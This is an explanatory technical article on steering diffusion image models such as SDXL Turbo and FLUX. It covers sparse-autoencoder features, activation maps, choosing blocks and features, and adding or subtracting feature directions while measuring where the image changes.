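# Steering image diffusion models with learned features and measuring where the image changes

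## Diffusion models, learned features and activation maps

Feature steering is a way to study diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind Stable Diffusion and many other text-to-image systems. While the model generates an image, a researcher turns one component of its internal activity, called a feature, up or down and compares the result with the image the model would otherwise have made. A small second network, called a sparse autoencoder, finds these features by decomposing the model's activations. Each feature has a direction in activation space and a map of where in the image it is active. The technique was developed in research on language models. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text-to-image diffusion models, and other groups have since tried it on different generators.

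### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. Training takes a clean image $z_0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, in proportions that depend on a time $t$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The image is nearly intact at small $t$, and almost nothing of it remains at the largest $t$. The network takes $z_t$ and $t$ as input and is trained to predict the noise $\epsilon$ by minimizing the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\|^2$, averaged over images, noise draws and times.

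Generation reverses the noising process. The sampler starts from pure noise, and the network predicts which part of its input is noise. Rearranging the mixing formula then gives an estimate of the clean image, $\hat z_0 = (z_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$. Early estimates are poor, so the sampler moves only part of the way towards the estimate, to a slightly less noisy $z$, and the network predicts again. Each such round is called a denoising step. The original denoising diffusion model took 1,000 steps. Later samplers take only tens, but each step still requires a full pass through a large network (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*). The number of steps also matters when studying activations, because a 50-step generation produces 50 sets of activations at every layer, and a feature can be active in some and inactive in others.

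Most of these systems do not work on pixels directly. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder to compress an image into a smaller grid, the latent, and then ran the diffusion process on latents. A decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in one pass. (That autoencoder has nothing to do with the sparse autoencoders below, apart from the name.)

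One-step and few-step models shorten the process further, usually by distillation, in which a fast student model learns from a slow teacher. In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023), the student starts with the weights of a pretrained diffusion model. It is then trained to produce images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones and, at the same time, to match the denoised estimates of a frozen teacher. The student needs one to four steps. This method was used to distill SDXL Turbo, the model in much of the feature-steering work, from SDXL, a latent diffusion model with a network three times larger than those of earlier Stable Diffusion versions (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*).

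A one-step model such as SDXL Turbo uses its first estimate as the final image, so there is only one set of activations to analyse and one occasion to intervene. This makes it convenient to study, but it cannot show how features develop over the course of a generation. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) uses the multi-step Stable Diffusion 1.4 for this reason.

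### How the prompt enters

A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or word fragment. The image network reads them through cross-attention. Rombach and colleagues write the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

where the queries $Q$ come from the image activations and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text vectors. Take one position in the image. Its query forms a dot product with the key of every word, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The position then receives the weighted mix of the words' values. Where a dog is taking shape, most of the weight may fall on "dog".

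The same blocks also contain self-attention, in which queries, keys and values all come from the image, so positions exchange information with each other. This matters when measuring where an image has changed, because a change at one position can affect the others within the same forward pass.

Cross-attention alone often follows the prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the prompt gives way at random to a null token $\varnothing$, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a condition. At each denoising step the sampler runs both versions and exaggerates the difference:

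$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $w$ is the guidance strength. When $w = 0$, the sampler uses only the prompted prediction. When $w = 2$, it takes three times the prompted prediction and subtracts twice the unprompted one. Stronger guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety.

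In text-to-image models, the null token, or "empty prompt", is typically the set of vectors the text encoder returns for an empty string, as *DiG-IN* (2023) explains. Cross-attention uses these vectors as usual and the model still generates an image, so an experimenter can use the empty prompt to test one feature alone. SDXL uses guidance by default, unlike SDXL Turbo. Guidance involves two passes per step, and the effect of changing a feature depends on how the experimenter treats each pass.

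### U-Nets, transformers and the residual stream

The two main layouts for image generators are the U-Net and the diffusion transformer. A U-Net shrinks the grid in stages to a bottleneck at the coarsest level, then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry activations directly from the shrinking path to the enlarging path. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and processes them as a sequence of tokens through a stack of identical blocks. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) showed that a transformer can replace the U-Net without loss of performance. Mainstream models used U-Nets until about 2023, according to *oboro* (2025), a paper on a transformer-based image model.

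Feature steering can treat U-Nets and diffusion transformers similarly because, at any given layer, both hold a grid of activation vectors, one per image position. A U-Net keeps them as an array of height $h$, width $w$ and depth $d$. *CASL* (2026), a study of sparse features in U-Nets, reshapes that array into a list of $h \times w$ tokens, the form a transformer uses. FLUX Schnell, a diffusion transformer to which Surkov and colleagues also applied the method, holds a 64 by 64 grid of vectors with 3,072 numbers each.

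The vectors accumulate their content as they go. A transformer block reads the grid, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream, and what one block contributes is its block update. In the notation of Surkov and colleagues, with $D^{in}$ and $D^{out}$ for the stream before and after the block and $(i,j)$ for a grid position,

$$\Delta D_{ij} = D^{out}_{ij} - D^{in}_{ij}$$

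An experimenter can decompose either a block's update or the stream itself. Surkov and colleagues decompose the updates of four of SDXL Turbo's eleven cross-attention blocks, and Tinaz and colleagues decompose cross-attention updates in Stable Diffusion 1.4. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of diffusion transformers, decomposes the stream after a chosen block. Features found in the stream may have been present since much earlier, whereas those found in an update reflect what that block has just written.

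### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation vector is hard to read because each of its numbers tends to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the network represents more properties than it has numbers, by giving each property a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Surkov and colleagues cite a lower bound of $\exp(d\varepsilon^2/8)$ on how many unit vectors fit in $d$ dimensions with pairwise dot products below $\varepsilon$. For the 1,280-number vectors in SDXL Turbo's studied blocks and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the bound is about 22,000. The scheme works as long as only a few properties are present at any one place.

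A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector $h$, converts it into a long list of coefficients $s$ that are mostly zero, and rebuilds $h$ from them. The version in Surkov and colleagues has the encoder

$$s = \text{ReLU}\left(\text{TopK}\left(W^{enc}(h - b_{pre}) + b_{act}\right)\right)$$

and the decoder

$$h' = W^{dec}s + b_{pre} = b_{pre} + \sum_\rho s_\rho \mathbf{f}_\rho$$

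TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, ReLU sets any negative entries to zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each feature $\rho$ has an activation, which is the coefficient $s_\rho$, and a feature direction, which is the column $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ of the decoder matrix. The directions all have length one here, so the activation is also the size of the feature's contribution. Training adjusts both matrices to make $\|h - h'\|^2$ small.

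Surkov and colleagues generated images for 1.5 million captions and stored the 256 update vectors that each image produced at a block, giving 384 million training vectors per block. They used the same SAE at every position in a block. Its dictionary has 5,120 features, four times the length of the vector, and at most ten are active at any position ($k = 10$).

Ten features do not rebuild the vector exactly. Across the four blocks, these SAEs explained between 59 and 74 percent of the variance. The researchers then replaced the original updates with the rebuilt ones, one block at a time. Replacing them at the block with the best score, 74 percent, changed the images most, by an average of 65 per pixel out of a possible 765 summed over the three colour channels. At the block with the worst score, the change was 44. A good reconstruction score is therefore a weak guide to how much the missing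 remainder affects the image. Raising $k$ shrinks the remainder, and the later SAEs in the same paper use $k = 160$.

An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that the reconstruction loss therefore determines what the SAE's dictionary represents. This loss doesn't take into account the image that the model generates, so the dictionary can include a direction because it explains variance in the activations, whether or not later layers use it.

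### The activation map

A feature's activation map $S^\rho$ is the $h$ by $w$ array of its coefficients, obtained by running the encoder at every position of the grid. The entries are mostly zeros. Researchers usually enlarge the map to the size of the image and overlay it as a heatmap.

In SDXL Turbo, the studied blocks have a 16 by 16 grid of positions, and the image is 512 by 512 pixels. Since $512/16 = 32$, each position corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels. The entry in row 5, column 12 of the map covers pixel rows 129 to 160 and pixel columns 353 to 384. A feature active at 20 of the 256 positions covers 20,480 pixels, just under 8 percent of the image.

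Activation maps are coarse, so a shirt button and the cloth around it may well share a patch. Defining an activation region also requires a threshold, and the size of the region depends on the threshold chosen. When Tinaz and colleagues compare maps with the outlines of objects, they rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and include everything above 0.1 in the region.

The vector at a position describes more than its own patch, because attention and convolution have already mixed in information from elsewhere in the image. Surkov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict a vector's row and column from the vector alone, and these were right 96 to 99 percent of the time, although SDXL Turbo adds no explicit position codes to its grid. Some features seem to be about location as much as content. One is active across the right-hand part of the image, and another is active on the bottom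 right of faces.

### What a map leaves open

Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the images in which it is most active and looking at what lies under the bright parts of its activation map. If those parts always show umbrellas, it is called the umbrella feature. Tinaz and colleagues state plainly that this evidence establishes only a correlation between the feature and the image.

The correlation can mislead about what a feature means. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied SAE features in vision encoders, which analyse images rather than generate them. They found pairs of features that are active on nearly the same regions of the same images but represent different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. They saw the difference when they scaled each feature up and down and decoded the altered activations into a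 picture.

They also measured how much such pictures help. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had to predict which of two photographs would activate a given feature more strongly, where guessing would score 50 percent. On bird photographs, using features from the DINOv3 encoder, it scored 66.3 percent after seeing only strongly activating examples and 68.2 percent when it also saw the altered pictures. Adding weakly activating examples instead of the altered pictures raised the score to 73.0 percent, and using all three raised it to 74.8 percent. On ImageNet, whose categories are broader, adding the altered pictures to the strong examples lowered the score from 74.7 to 71.4 percent. The altered pictures therefore gave only a modest gain, and not on every dataset. The test also measures only how well the model predicts when a feature is active, which is just part of what one wants to know about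 the feature.

A feature with a readable activation map may not change the image as expected when it is amplified or suppressed. Surkov and colleagues generated a film-style picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue and examined the nine most active features of one block. Most had readable maps, which marked things like party decorations, suit buttons, an animal's lower jaw, collars and pavilions. When the researchers amplified and suppressed the features, six changed the picture as expected. Three, including the pavilion feature, did not, and their maps gave no indication of this. The results were judged by eye on a single prompt, so the proportion means little.

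Such surprises can occur because the map comes from the encoder, which detects a pattern in the activations, while the effect depends on the feature direction and how later layers process it. Xu and colleagues found that features which produce more of the requested change do not reliably leave the rest of the image unchanged. They similarly explain that they select features by what activates them, while the spread of the effect depends on what the direction adds to the model's activations.

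Connecting a feature's activation map to its effect on the image requires an intervention. The experimenter generates two images from the same prompt and starting noise, adding or subtracting the feature's direction during generation of only one of them. Comparing the images shows what changed and whether it changed where the map was bright.

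## Choosing the layer and the feature

Before generating that pair of images, the experimenter has to choose which block of the network to intervene in and which of several thousand features to steer. A poor choice can make the experiment uninformative. For instance, if the chosen block barely affects the image, even a well-defined feature will look weak.

### Which blocks shape the image

SDXL Turbo has eleven transformer blocks with cross-attention: four on the shrinking path of the U-Net, one at the bottleneck and six on the enlarging path. Their short names, such as down.2.1, come from the software. In this example, "down" stands for the shrinking path, 2 for the stage and 1 for the block within that stage, with both counts starting at zero.

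Surkov and colleagues narrowed the eleven down by ablation. They removed one block's update at a time, so that the activations passed through that block unchanged, and left the other ten blocks alone. They did this for five prompts, among them a cartoon dog with a ball and an astronaut riding a pig on the moon, and compared the results with the normal images by eye. Four consecutive blocks in the middle of the network had a relatively large effect, and the researchers trained SAEs on those:

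- Removing down.2.1 changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects and the framing.
- Removing mid.0 had a subtler effect, which the researchers found hard to put into words.
- up.0.0 seemed to add local detail, since the composition mostly survived without it.
- up.0.1 seemed to add most of the colours and textures.

Two of these roles have outside support. In *InstantStyle*, Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024) fed a reference picture into SDXL through an add-on that puts image features into cross-attention, and examined the attention layers separately. They found that up.0.1 controlled colour, material and atmosphere, while down.2.1 controlled structure and composition. Adding information to a block is a different test from removing its update, so the agreement is some evidence for these roles. The two studies are not fully independent, though. Surkov and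 colleagues credit the name "style block" to a video by Matteo Spinelli, who co-wrote *InstantStyle*, so they had some idea of what to expect when they judged the images.

For each feature, they also took the average colour under its activation map and measured how far the pixels there lay from that average, on a scale that ends at 765. The mean distance was 74 for features of up.0.1, the style block, and about 85 for those of the other three blocks, so up.0.1 features activate on more uniformly coloured areas. In RIEBench, their image-editing benchmark, most of the features used came from up.0.1 for edits to colour, material, background or style, and from up.0.0 for other edits.

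One-word roles simplify what the blocks do. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) gave one SDXL block a different prompt from all the others. In one block this changed the subject but not the background, and in another it did the reverse, so "content" may not belong to a single block. *One-shot Embroidery Customization via Contrastive LoRA Modulation* (2025) compared SDXL's self-attention outputs for pairs of images, an embroidery and the matching plain design. The outputs differed most in down.1.1, down.2.0, up.0.1 and up.0.2, and only one of these is among the four blocks with SAEs. Steering fine stitching might therefore require a block that the ablation test did not pick out, though a difference in activations does not prove that changing those blocks would change the stitching.

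The best place to intervene can depend on the prompt. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained a small edit that adds spectacles to characters in SDXL Turbo. The edit worked on the shrinking path for a picture of Simba, but it worked best on the enlarging path for Jack Sparrow. Two prompts are very little evidence, and the edit was not an SAE feature, but it would be sensible to repeat the ablation test on the prompts one plans to use.

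### Training a dictionary for the chosen layer

The main settings of an SAE are the number of features and $k$. Surkov and colleagues varied both, starting from 5,120 features and $k = 10$. For down.2.1, reducing the number of features to 640 lowered the explained variance from 73.7 to 62.8 percent, while doubling $k$ to 20 with 5,120 features raised it to 78.8 percent. They used values of $k$ up to 160 in their editing tests, but Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) warn that a larger $k$ may make features harder to interpret, in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*.

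Many SAEs end up with dead features, which are almost never active and so take up space in the dictionary for nothing. The usual remedy is a second term in the training loss. In the form that Tinaz and colleagues use, the loss is

$$\|h - h'\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat e\|^2, \qquad e = h - h'$$

where $e$ is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild and $\hat e$ is an attempt to rebuild it from dead features only, up to 256 of them. This gives the dead features something to learn from. Surkov and colleagues used a similar term and found no dead features after training.

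For Flux Schnell, the same group chose layer 18 because its activations had larger norms than those of other layers, and exploratory ablation and steering supported the choice. They ran the model on a million prompts, kept a random tenth of the update vectors from each image (410 of 4,096) and trained a dictionary of 12,288 features with $k = 20$. Shabalin and colleagues also worked mainly at layer 18 of this model, but they decomposed the residual stream instead of the block update.

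In a multi-step model, the experimenter must also choose a denoising step. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for three blocks around the bottleneck, for three denoising steps, and for the prompted and unprompted passes of classifier-free guidance. Each SAE has its own list of features, so an experimenter who finds a painting feature halfway through denoising has to look for its counterpart at the first step.

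### Top images and captions

The top images that give a feature its name can also guide the choice. Surkov and colleagues rank images by the feature's average activation over the whole map:

$$a_\rho = \frac{1}{wh}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\sum_{j=1}^{w} S^\rho_{ij}$$

Ranking images by a feature's average activation across the image favors those where the feature is active over a large area. The top images for a spectacles feature will tend to be close-ups, and a crowd in which one person wears glasses will rank low.

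Four blocks with 5,120 features each make 20,480 features, which is too many to inspect by hand. For down.2.1, the researchers had GPT-4o, a vision-language model, write a caption for each feature. The model received images in which the feature was inactive, then a series with rising activation, then the five with the highest activation. It also received copies of the activating images with the inactive areas faded or hidden, so that the active areas stood out. It had to describe in at most 15 words what the images had in common.

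To check the captions, the researchers measured CLIP similarity between each caption and the feature's top images. It averaged 0.21, compared with 0.12 for the random baseline and 0.25 for images generated from the caption itself. They also generated images from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each caption. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60 percent of these images and covered more than a tenth of the area in 40 percent, compared with random baselines of 6 percent and 0.3 percent. The captions are therefore informative, but a feature chosen by its caption will often be inactive on a prompt that seems to match the caption.

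Some captions are also too vague to test. A reader can predict from "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" what should appear when the feature goes up, but can predict little from "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". For the other three blocks, whose features have subtler effects, the researchers found the captions unsatisfactory and did not use them. Those blocks include up.0.0 and up.0.1, which supplied most of the features for their edits.

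Shabalin and colleagues also automated the checking. Gemini 2.0 Flash writes an explanation of a feature from images with the active areas painted blue, then judges whether individual images fit that explanation. They used the resulting accuracy to compare SAE features with a dictionary of activation vectors taken directly from the data. The two scored about equally well, but by eye the SAE features more often stood for concrete objects such as hats and faces, while the others mostly stood for colours, textures and regions. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from a high score which kind of feature they have.

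### Overlap with objects

Tinaz and colleagues object to captions from language models on several grounds. These models are weak at spatial relations and counting, they sometimes report objects that are not there, and the wording of the instructions affects the answer. Captioning is also too expensive to run on large numbers of images, so each caption rests on a few dozen at most. Their alternative uses no captions. They generated images for 40,000 prompts, and a chain of vision models tagged, located and outlined the objects in them. They then compared each feature's activation region $A$ with each object mask $B$ by intersection over union:

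$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the intersection over union (IoU) between the positions where a feature is active and the positions an object covers exceeds 0.5, the object's name goes on the feature's list of labels. Suppose a dog covers 40 positions of the grid and a feature is active at 30, of which 25 lie on the dog. The union has $40 + 30 - 25 = 45$ positions, so the IoU is $25/45 = 0.56$ and the feature gets the label "dog". One real feature's list includes pasture, lawn, backyard and golf course, which together describe the feature better than any one of them does.

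This method needs a vision pipeline that can recognize the relevant objects, and it works best for features that cover whole objects. A feature active only on the dog's head, at 10 of the dog's 40 positions, scores 0.25 and does not get the label "dog", even if it would be useful for steering. It could get the label "head", but only if the pipeline outlines heads separately. Style features are harder to label because they are active almost everywhere and match no outline. To find features for a cartoon look and for paintings, the researchers used the object lists and also inspected the top images by eye.

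### Differences between two generations

An experimenter who already knows what change to make can let the model show which features go with it. Surkov and colleagues generate two images from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes". Here the bunny is the target, the image to be edited, and the pig is the source of the new features. A segmentation model outlines both animals. For each feature $\rho$, they average the activation inside each object mask $M$,

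$$s_\rho^{\text{src}} = \frac{1}{|M^{\text{src}}|}\sum_{i,j \in M^{\text{src}}} S^\rho_{ij}$$

and likewise for the target, and then rank the features by

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{src}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{src}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{tgt}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{tgt}}}$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of the total activation inside the mask. If a feature supplies 5 percent of the activation on the pig and 1 percent on the bunny, its score is 0.04. High scores mark features to add to the bunny, and strongly negative ones mark features to subtract. Dividing by the total prevents a feature from ranking high just because everything is more active in one of the two images.

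The ranking needs no captions and works for any difference that can be described in a prompt. However, the experimenter must first generate the image they want, with access to its activations, and both object masks must be right. These conditions often aren't met. The researchers inspected the first 50 prompt pairs in each of nine edit categories and kept only 296 of the 450.

Even with good masks, the ranking picks up everything that differs between the two images, including accidental changes of pose or lighting, and misses whatever they share. Few of the selected features came from down.2.1, which surprised the researchers because steering by hand with features from that block had strong effects. One likely reason is that two images with the same noise and nearly the same prompt have similar compositions, so the composition features largely cancel out.

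### Searching with text

Xu and colleagues designed D-Scope (September 2026) to go from a phrase to a feature without using captions or generating the desired image first. It relies on SigLIP 2, a pair of encoders that map images and texts into one embedding space.

They first build an index from 10,000 generated images. For each feature, they find the position where it is most active in each image and keep the 64 images with the highest peaks. Around each peak they cut out a patch of four by four grid cells. Using the peak in place of the average means that small objects can count as much as large ones. They then embed the patches and average them, with the activations $a_{ij}$ as weights, to get one centroid per feature:

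$$\mathbf v_i = \nu\!\left(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,\nu(E_V(P_{ij}))\right)$$

$P_{ij}$ is a patch, $E_V$ is the image encoder, and $\nu$ scales a vector to length one. Direct retrieval embeds the query, for example "red dress", as a unit vector $\mathbf t(q)$ and selects the feature whose centroid has the largest dot product with it. Contrastive retrieval first subtracts a reference text:

$$\mathbf r = \nu\big(\mathbf t(\text{red dress}) - \mathbf t(\text{dress})\big)$$

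A made-up example with two-number embeddings shows why this helps. The first number represents dresses and the second redness, so "dress" is $(1, 0)$ and "red dress" is $(0.8, 0.6)$. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" gives $(-0.2, 0.6)$, or $(-0.32, 0.95)$ when scaled to unit length.

| Feature | Centroid | Direct score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresses of any colour | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.32 |
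| Red things of any kind | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Red dresses only | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.32 |

If the dictionary has no feature for red dresses, direct retrieval selects the general dress feature, which doesn't help when the image already contains a dress. Contrastive retrieval selects the feature for red. It would select that feature even if the dictionary had one for red dresses. This does little harm when the intervention mask covers only the dress. If the original prompt includes a colour, as in "a green dress", the reference includes it too.

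In steering tests with 15 dictionaries on each of three generators, contrastive retrieval produced higher average alignment with the query than direct retrieval in all 45 comparisons, but it did not consistently preserve the rest of the image better.

Text search can find only the features in its index. The index leaves out any feature that is active in fewer than 64 of the 10,000 images, which excludes features for rare things. Across the 30 dictionaries that Xu and colleagues indexed, only 41 percent of features were included, and in the worst dictionary only 373 of 18,432 were. The search always returns its best match, even if nothing in the dictionary fits the query, so the experimenter should look at the patches before trusting the result.

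### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee usable features

Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs to see how training affects the features available. They used five layers from each of two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, with three kinds of SAE and five ways of preparing the input or setting the initial bias. The three kinds were TopK SAEs, L1 SAEs, which penalize the sum of the activations, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each feature. Every dictionary had 18,432 features.

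They measured three things. Explained variance is the usual reconstruction score:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x - \hat x)}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

Utilization is the share of features that were active at least once during the last 256,000 training vectors. Coverage is the share of 184 randomly sampled features that were active in at least 64 of 1,000 images. Five of the Nitro dictionaries show how far these can diverge:

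| Layer | SAE and initial bias | Explained variance | Utilization | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | TopK, zero | 0.9997 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | TopK, mean | 0.9997 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| 2 | L1, geometric median | 0.9801 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 14 | TopK, mean | 0.9731 | 95.5% | 52.2% |
| 26 | TopK, mean | 0.9450 | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The first dictionary reconstructs its input almost perfectly with about 280 working features out of 18,432. Only one of the 184 sampled features was active in enough images to count. The dictionary at layer 26 has by far the worst reconstruction of the five, but nearly all its features are available. The same pattern held in all 30 matched comparisons between layers 2 and 26, with layer 26 having lower explained variance and higher utilization.

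The coverage test is strict, because a good feature for accordions would fail it unless accordions appeared in 6.4 percent of the images. But rare subjects cannot explain the utilization figure. If 98.5 percent of the features are inactive over a quarter of a million vectors, most of the dictionary is wasted.

An SAE can explain most of a layer's variance with very few working features if that variance is concentrated in a few directions. Suppose 98 percent of the variance lies along a single direction, while 200 other directions share the remaining 2 percent. An SAE with one working feature can then score 0.98 without representing any of the other 200. Shabalin and colleagues found a similar concentration in Flux, where a few dozen directions hold most of the variance in the residual stream. Their first SAEs explained more than 60 percent of the variance, yet over 99 percent of the features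 were dead. The researchers do not know what the dominant directions represent. Their guesses include position and the model's encoding of noise, neither of which would help much in steering the content of an image.

As a remedy, they whitened the activations before training. They rotated the data onto its principal components, subtracted the mean and divided each component by its standard deviation, so that small components counted as much as large ones. The share of dead features fell below 30 percent. Xu and colleagues got a similar benefit more simply, by starting the SAE's bias at the mean or geometric median of the activations instead of at zero. This raised utilization in every matched comparison, although it can still leave most of a dictionary unused, as in the second row of the table.

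A feature can also be active often without having a meaning that steering could test. Tinaz and colleagues found features that are active only in a particular corner or along one edge of the image, whatever the image shows. They suspect that these are a by-product of TopK training. If fewer than $k$ meaningful features apply at some position, the SAE can still reduce its reconstruction error slightly by filling the remaining slots with directions tied to location.

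A larger index offers more features to choose from but does not always improve steering. In the steering tests by Xu and colleagues, the three dictionaries with the smallest indexes always gave the weakest results. Among the other twelve, those with larger indexes tended to steer better on the SANA models and worse on Nitro.

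## Adding or subtracting the feature direction during sampling

After choosing a block and a feature, the experimenter adds one vector at each grid position. The result depends heavily on the vector's size and where in the network it is added. In models with classifier-free guidance, it also depends on which of the two passes receives the vector.

### The paired generation

The experiment needs two generations that differ only in the edit:

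1. Fix the prompt, the starting noise, the resolution, the number of denoising steps and the guidance strength. If the sampler injects fresh noise between steps, fix that too.
2. Generate the original image. Save the chosen block's update at every grid position, and run the SAE's encoder on it to get the activation map.
3. Choose the intervention mask and the strength.
4. Generate again from the same settings. Once the chosen block has computed its update, add a multiple of the feature direction at the masked positions and let the rest of the network run as usual.
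5. Compare the two images.

Running step 4 once with a strength of zero is a useful check because the two images should then be identical. If they aren't, something other than the feature differs between the runs.

Xu and colleagues work this way in their steering tests. They outline the target object in the original image with a segmentation model, SAM 3, and convert the outline into a mask on the token grid. They then vary the steering strength while keeping the prompt, noise, mask and sampler settings fixed. Taking the mask from the original image is sensible, since a strong edit can move or reshape the object.

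In a one-step model, the chosen block receives the same input in both runs because the edit comes after it. In a multi-step model, the first edit has changed the latent by the second step, so the block's activations differ between the runs from then on. An experimenter who wants to scale the edit by the activation map can either use the map saved from the original run or compute a new one at each step. Computing a new map creates feedback, since a successful amplification can raise the activation and so enlarge the next addition. Using the saved map keeps the size of the edit fixed, but the map may point to places where the object no longer is.

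### Two ways to set the amount

Surkov and colleagues use two forms of the edit. The one they call activation modulation adds the direction in proportion to the feature's own activation at each position:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\, S^\rho_{ij}\, \mathbf{f}_\rho$$

Here $\Delta D_{ij}$ is the block update, $S^\rho_{ij}$ the entry of the activation map, $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ the feature direction and $\beta$ the strength. The update does not change at positions where the map is zero. Modulation strengthens or weakens the feature only where it is already active, which tests what the feature contributes to this particular image.

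The other form ignores the activation map. The experimenter draws a mask $M$ of ones and zeros and adds the same amount $\alpha$ at every masked position:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \alpha\, M_{ij}\, \mathbf{f}_\rho$$

Adding the feature direction somewhere new tests what it does there. This works even if the feature is inactive in the original image. For example, researchers used it to put a tiger texture on a pirate's face.

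Suppose a feature has activations of 4, 1 and 0 at three positions. Modulation with $\beta = 2$ adds 8, 2 and 0. A fixed addition with $\alpha = 5$ and a mask over all three adds 5 at each position, including the inactive one.

Modulation and fixed addition can give different results without either being wrong. If modulation changes nothing, the feature may have been too weak in this image to matter, and a fixed addition of the same direction could still have a large effect. If a fixed addition produces tiger stripes, that shows the direction can produce them, but not that the feature was responsible for anything in the original picture.

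The best mask depends on the block. Surkov and colleagues turned features on across the whole grid for unrelated prompts and judged that this worked poorly for up.0.1, the style block, because its features usually act locally. By brushing small masks in their editing app, they could change one texture after another in the same image and leave the rest largely unchanged. Tinaz and colleagues also varied the mask, using single quadrants of the image for objects and the whole grid for styles.

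In RIEBench, Surkov and colleagues also use mixtures of the two forms. To give a bunny the features of a pig, they add the pig's features at the positions where the pig had them, which preserves the spatial pattern. To turn a black raven white, they average each feature over the white raven and insert that value uniformly within the black raven's outline, because the two outlines don't match. To change the style, they set one value across the entire grid. After trying this to turn a photograph of a clown into pixel art, they concluded that they should have used fewer features and probably a lower strength.

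### Suppression and removal

After modulation, the feature's coefficient at a position is $(1+\beta)$ times what it was:

| Strength $\beta$ | Coefficient where the activation was 4 | Coefficient where the activation was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −36 | −9 |
| −5 | −16 | −4 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (original) | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 24 | 6 |
| 10 | 44 | 11 |

Only $\beta = -1$ ablates the feature, removing its contribution exactly. Values between −1 and 0 weaken it, while strong "suppression" goes far past removal. At −5, for example, the direction is present with the opposite sign and four times its original size. The SAE's encoder ends in a ReLU and never produces a negative coefficient, so a value of −16 gives the feature a coefficient that the encoder would never produce for a normal image.

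Surkov and colleagues speak of turning features off in the sloth case study, but the strength they used was −6, which turns an activation of 4 into −20. Their measurements of where the image changes use strengths of −10, −5, 5 and 10, so neither the case study nor the measurements show what happens when a feature is merely absent.

In the style block, suppressing a feature often produced the counterpart of amplifying it, which looks like the effect of a reversed direction. Amplifying feature 3936 gave orange, and suppressing it gave blue. Another feature gave shadow in one direction and light in the other. The shift to blue suggests a push in the opposite direction, since removing an orange contribution could well just make a picture less orange. A run at $\beta = -1$ would help distinguish removal from reversal.

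Other work multiplies the coefficient instead of adding to it, which makes the numbers easy to misread. A multiplier of $m$ is the same as $\beta = m - 1$, so a multiplier of 0 removes the feature. *SAeUron* (2025), a method for making a diffusion model forget a concept, describes its chosen features as "ablated", but it scales them by a negative multiplier, which also takes them past zero.

In a separate experiment on suppressing artistic styles, Xu and colleagues set the multiplier to minus the feature's average activation on images in the target style, and apply it only where the current activation exceeds a threshold. If the average is 2, an activation of 4 becomes −8, which corresponds to $\beta = -3$. This rule changes features with higher average activations more per unit of activation, so the effects of different features are hard to compare.

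Even exact removal with $\beta = -1$ is only one of the possible meanings of "removing a feature". *Angular Steering* (2025), a paper on language models, describes directional ablation, which deletes everything that lies along a unit direction $\hat{d}$:

$$h' = h - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top} h$$

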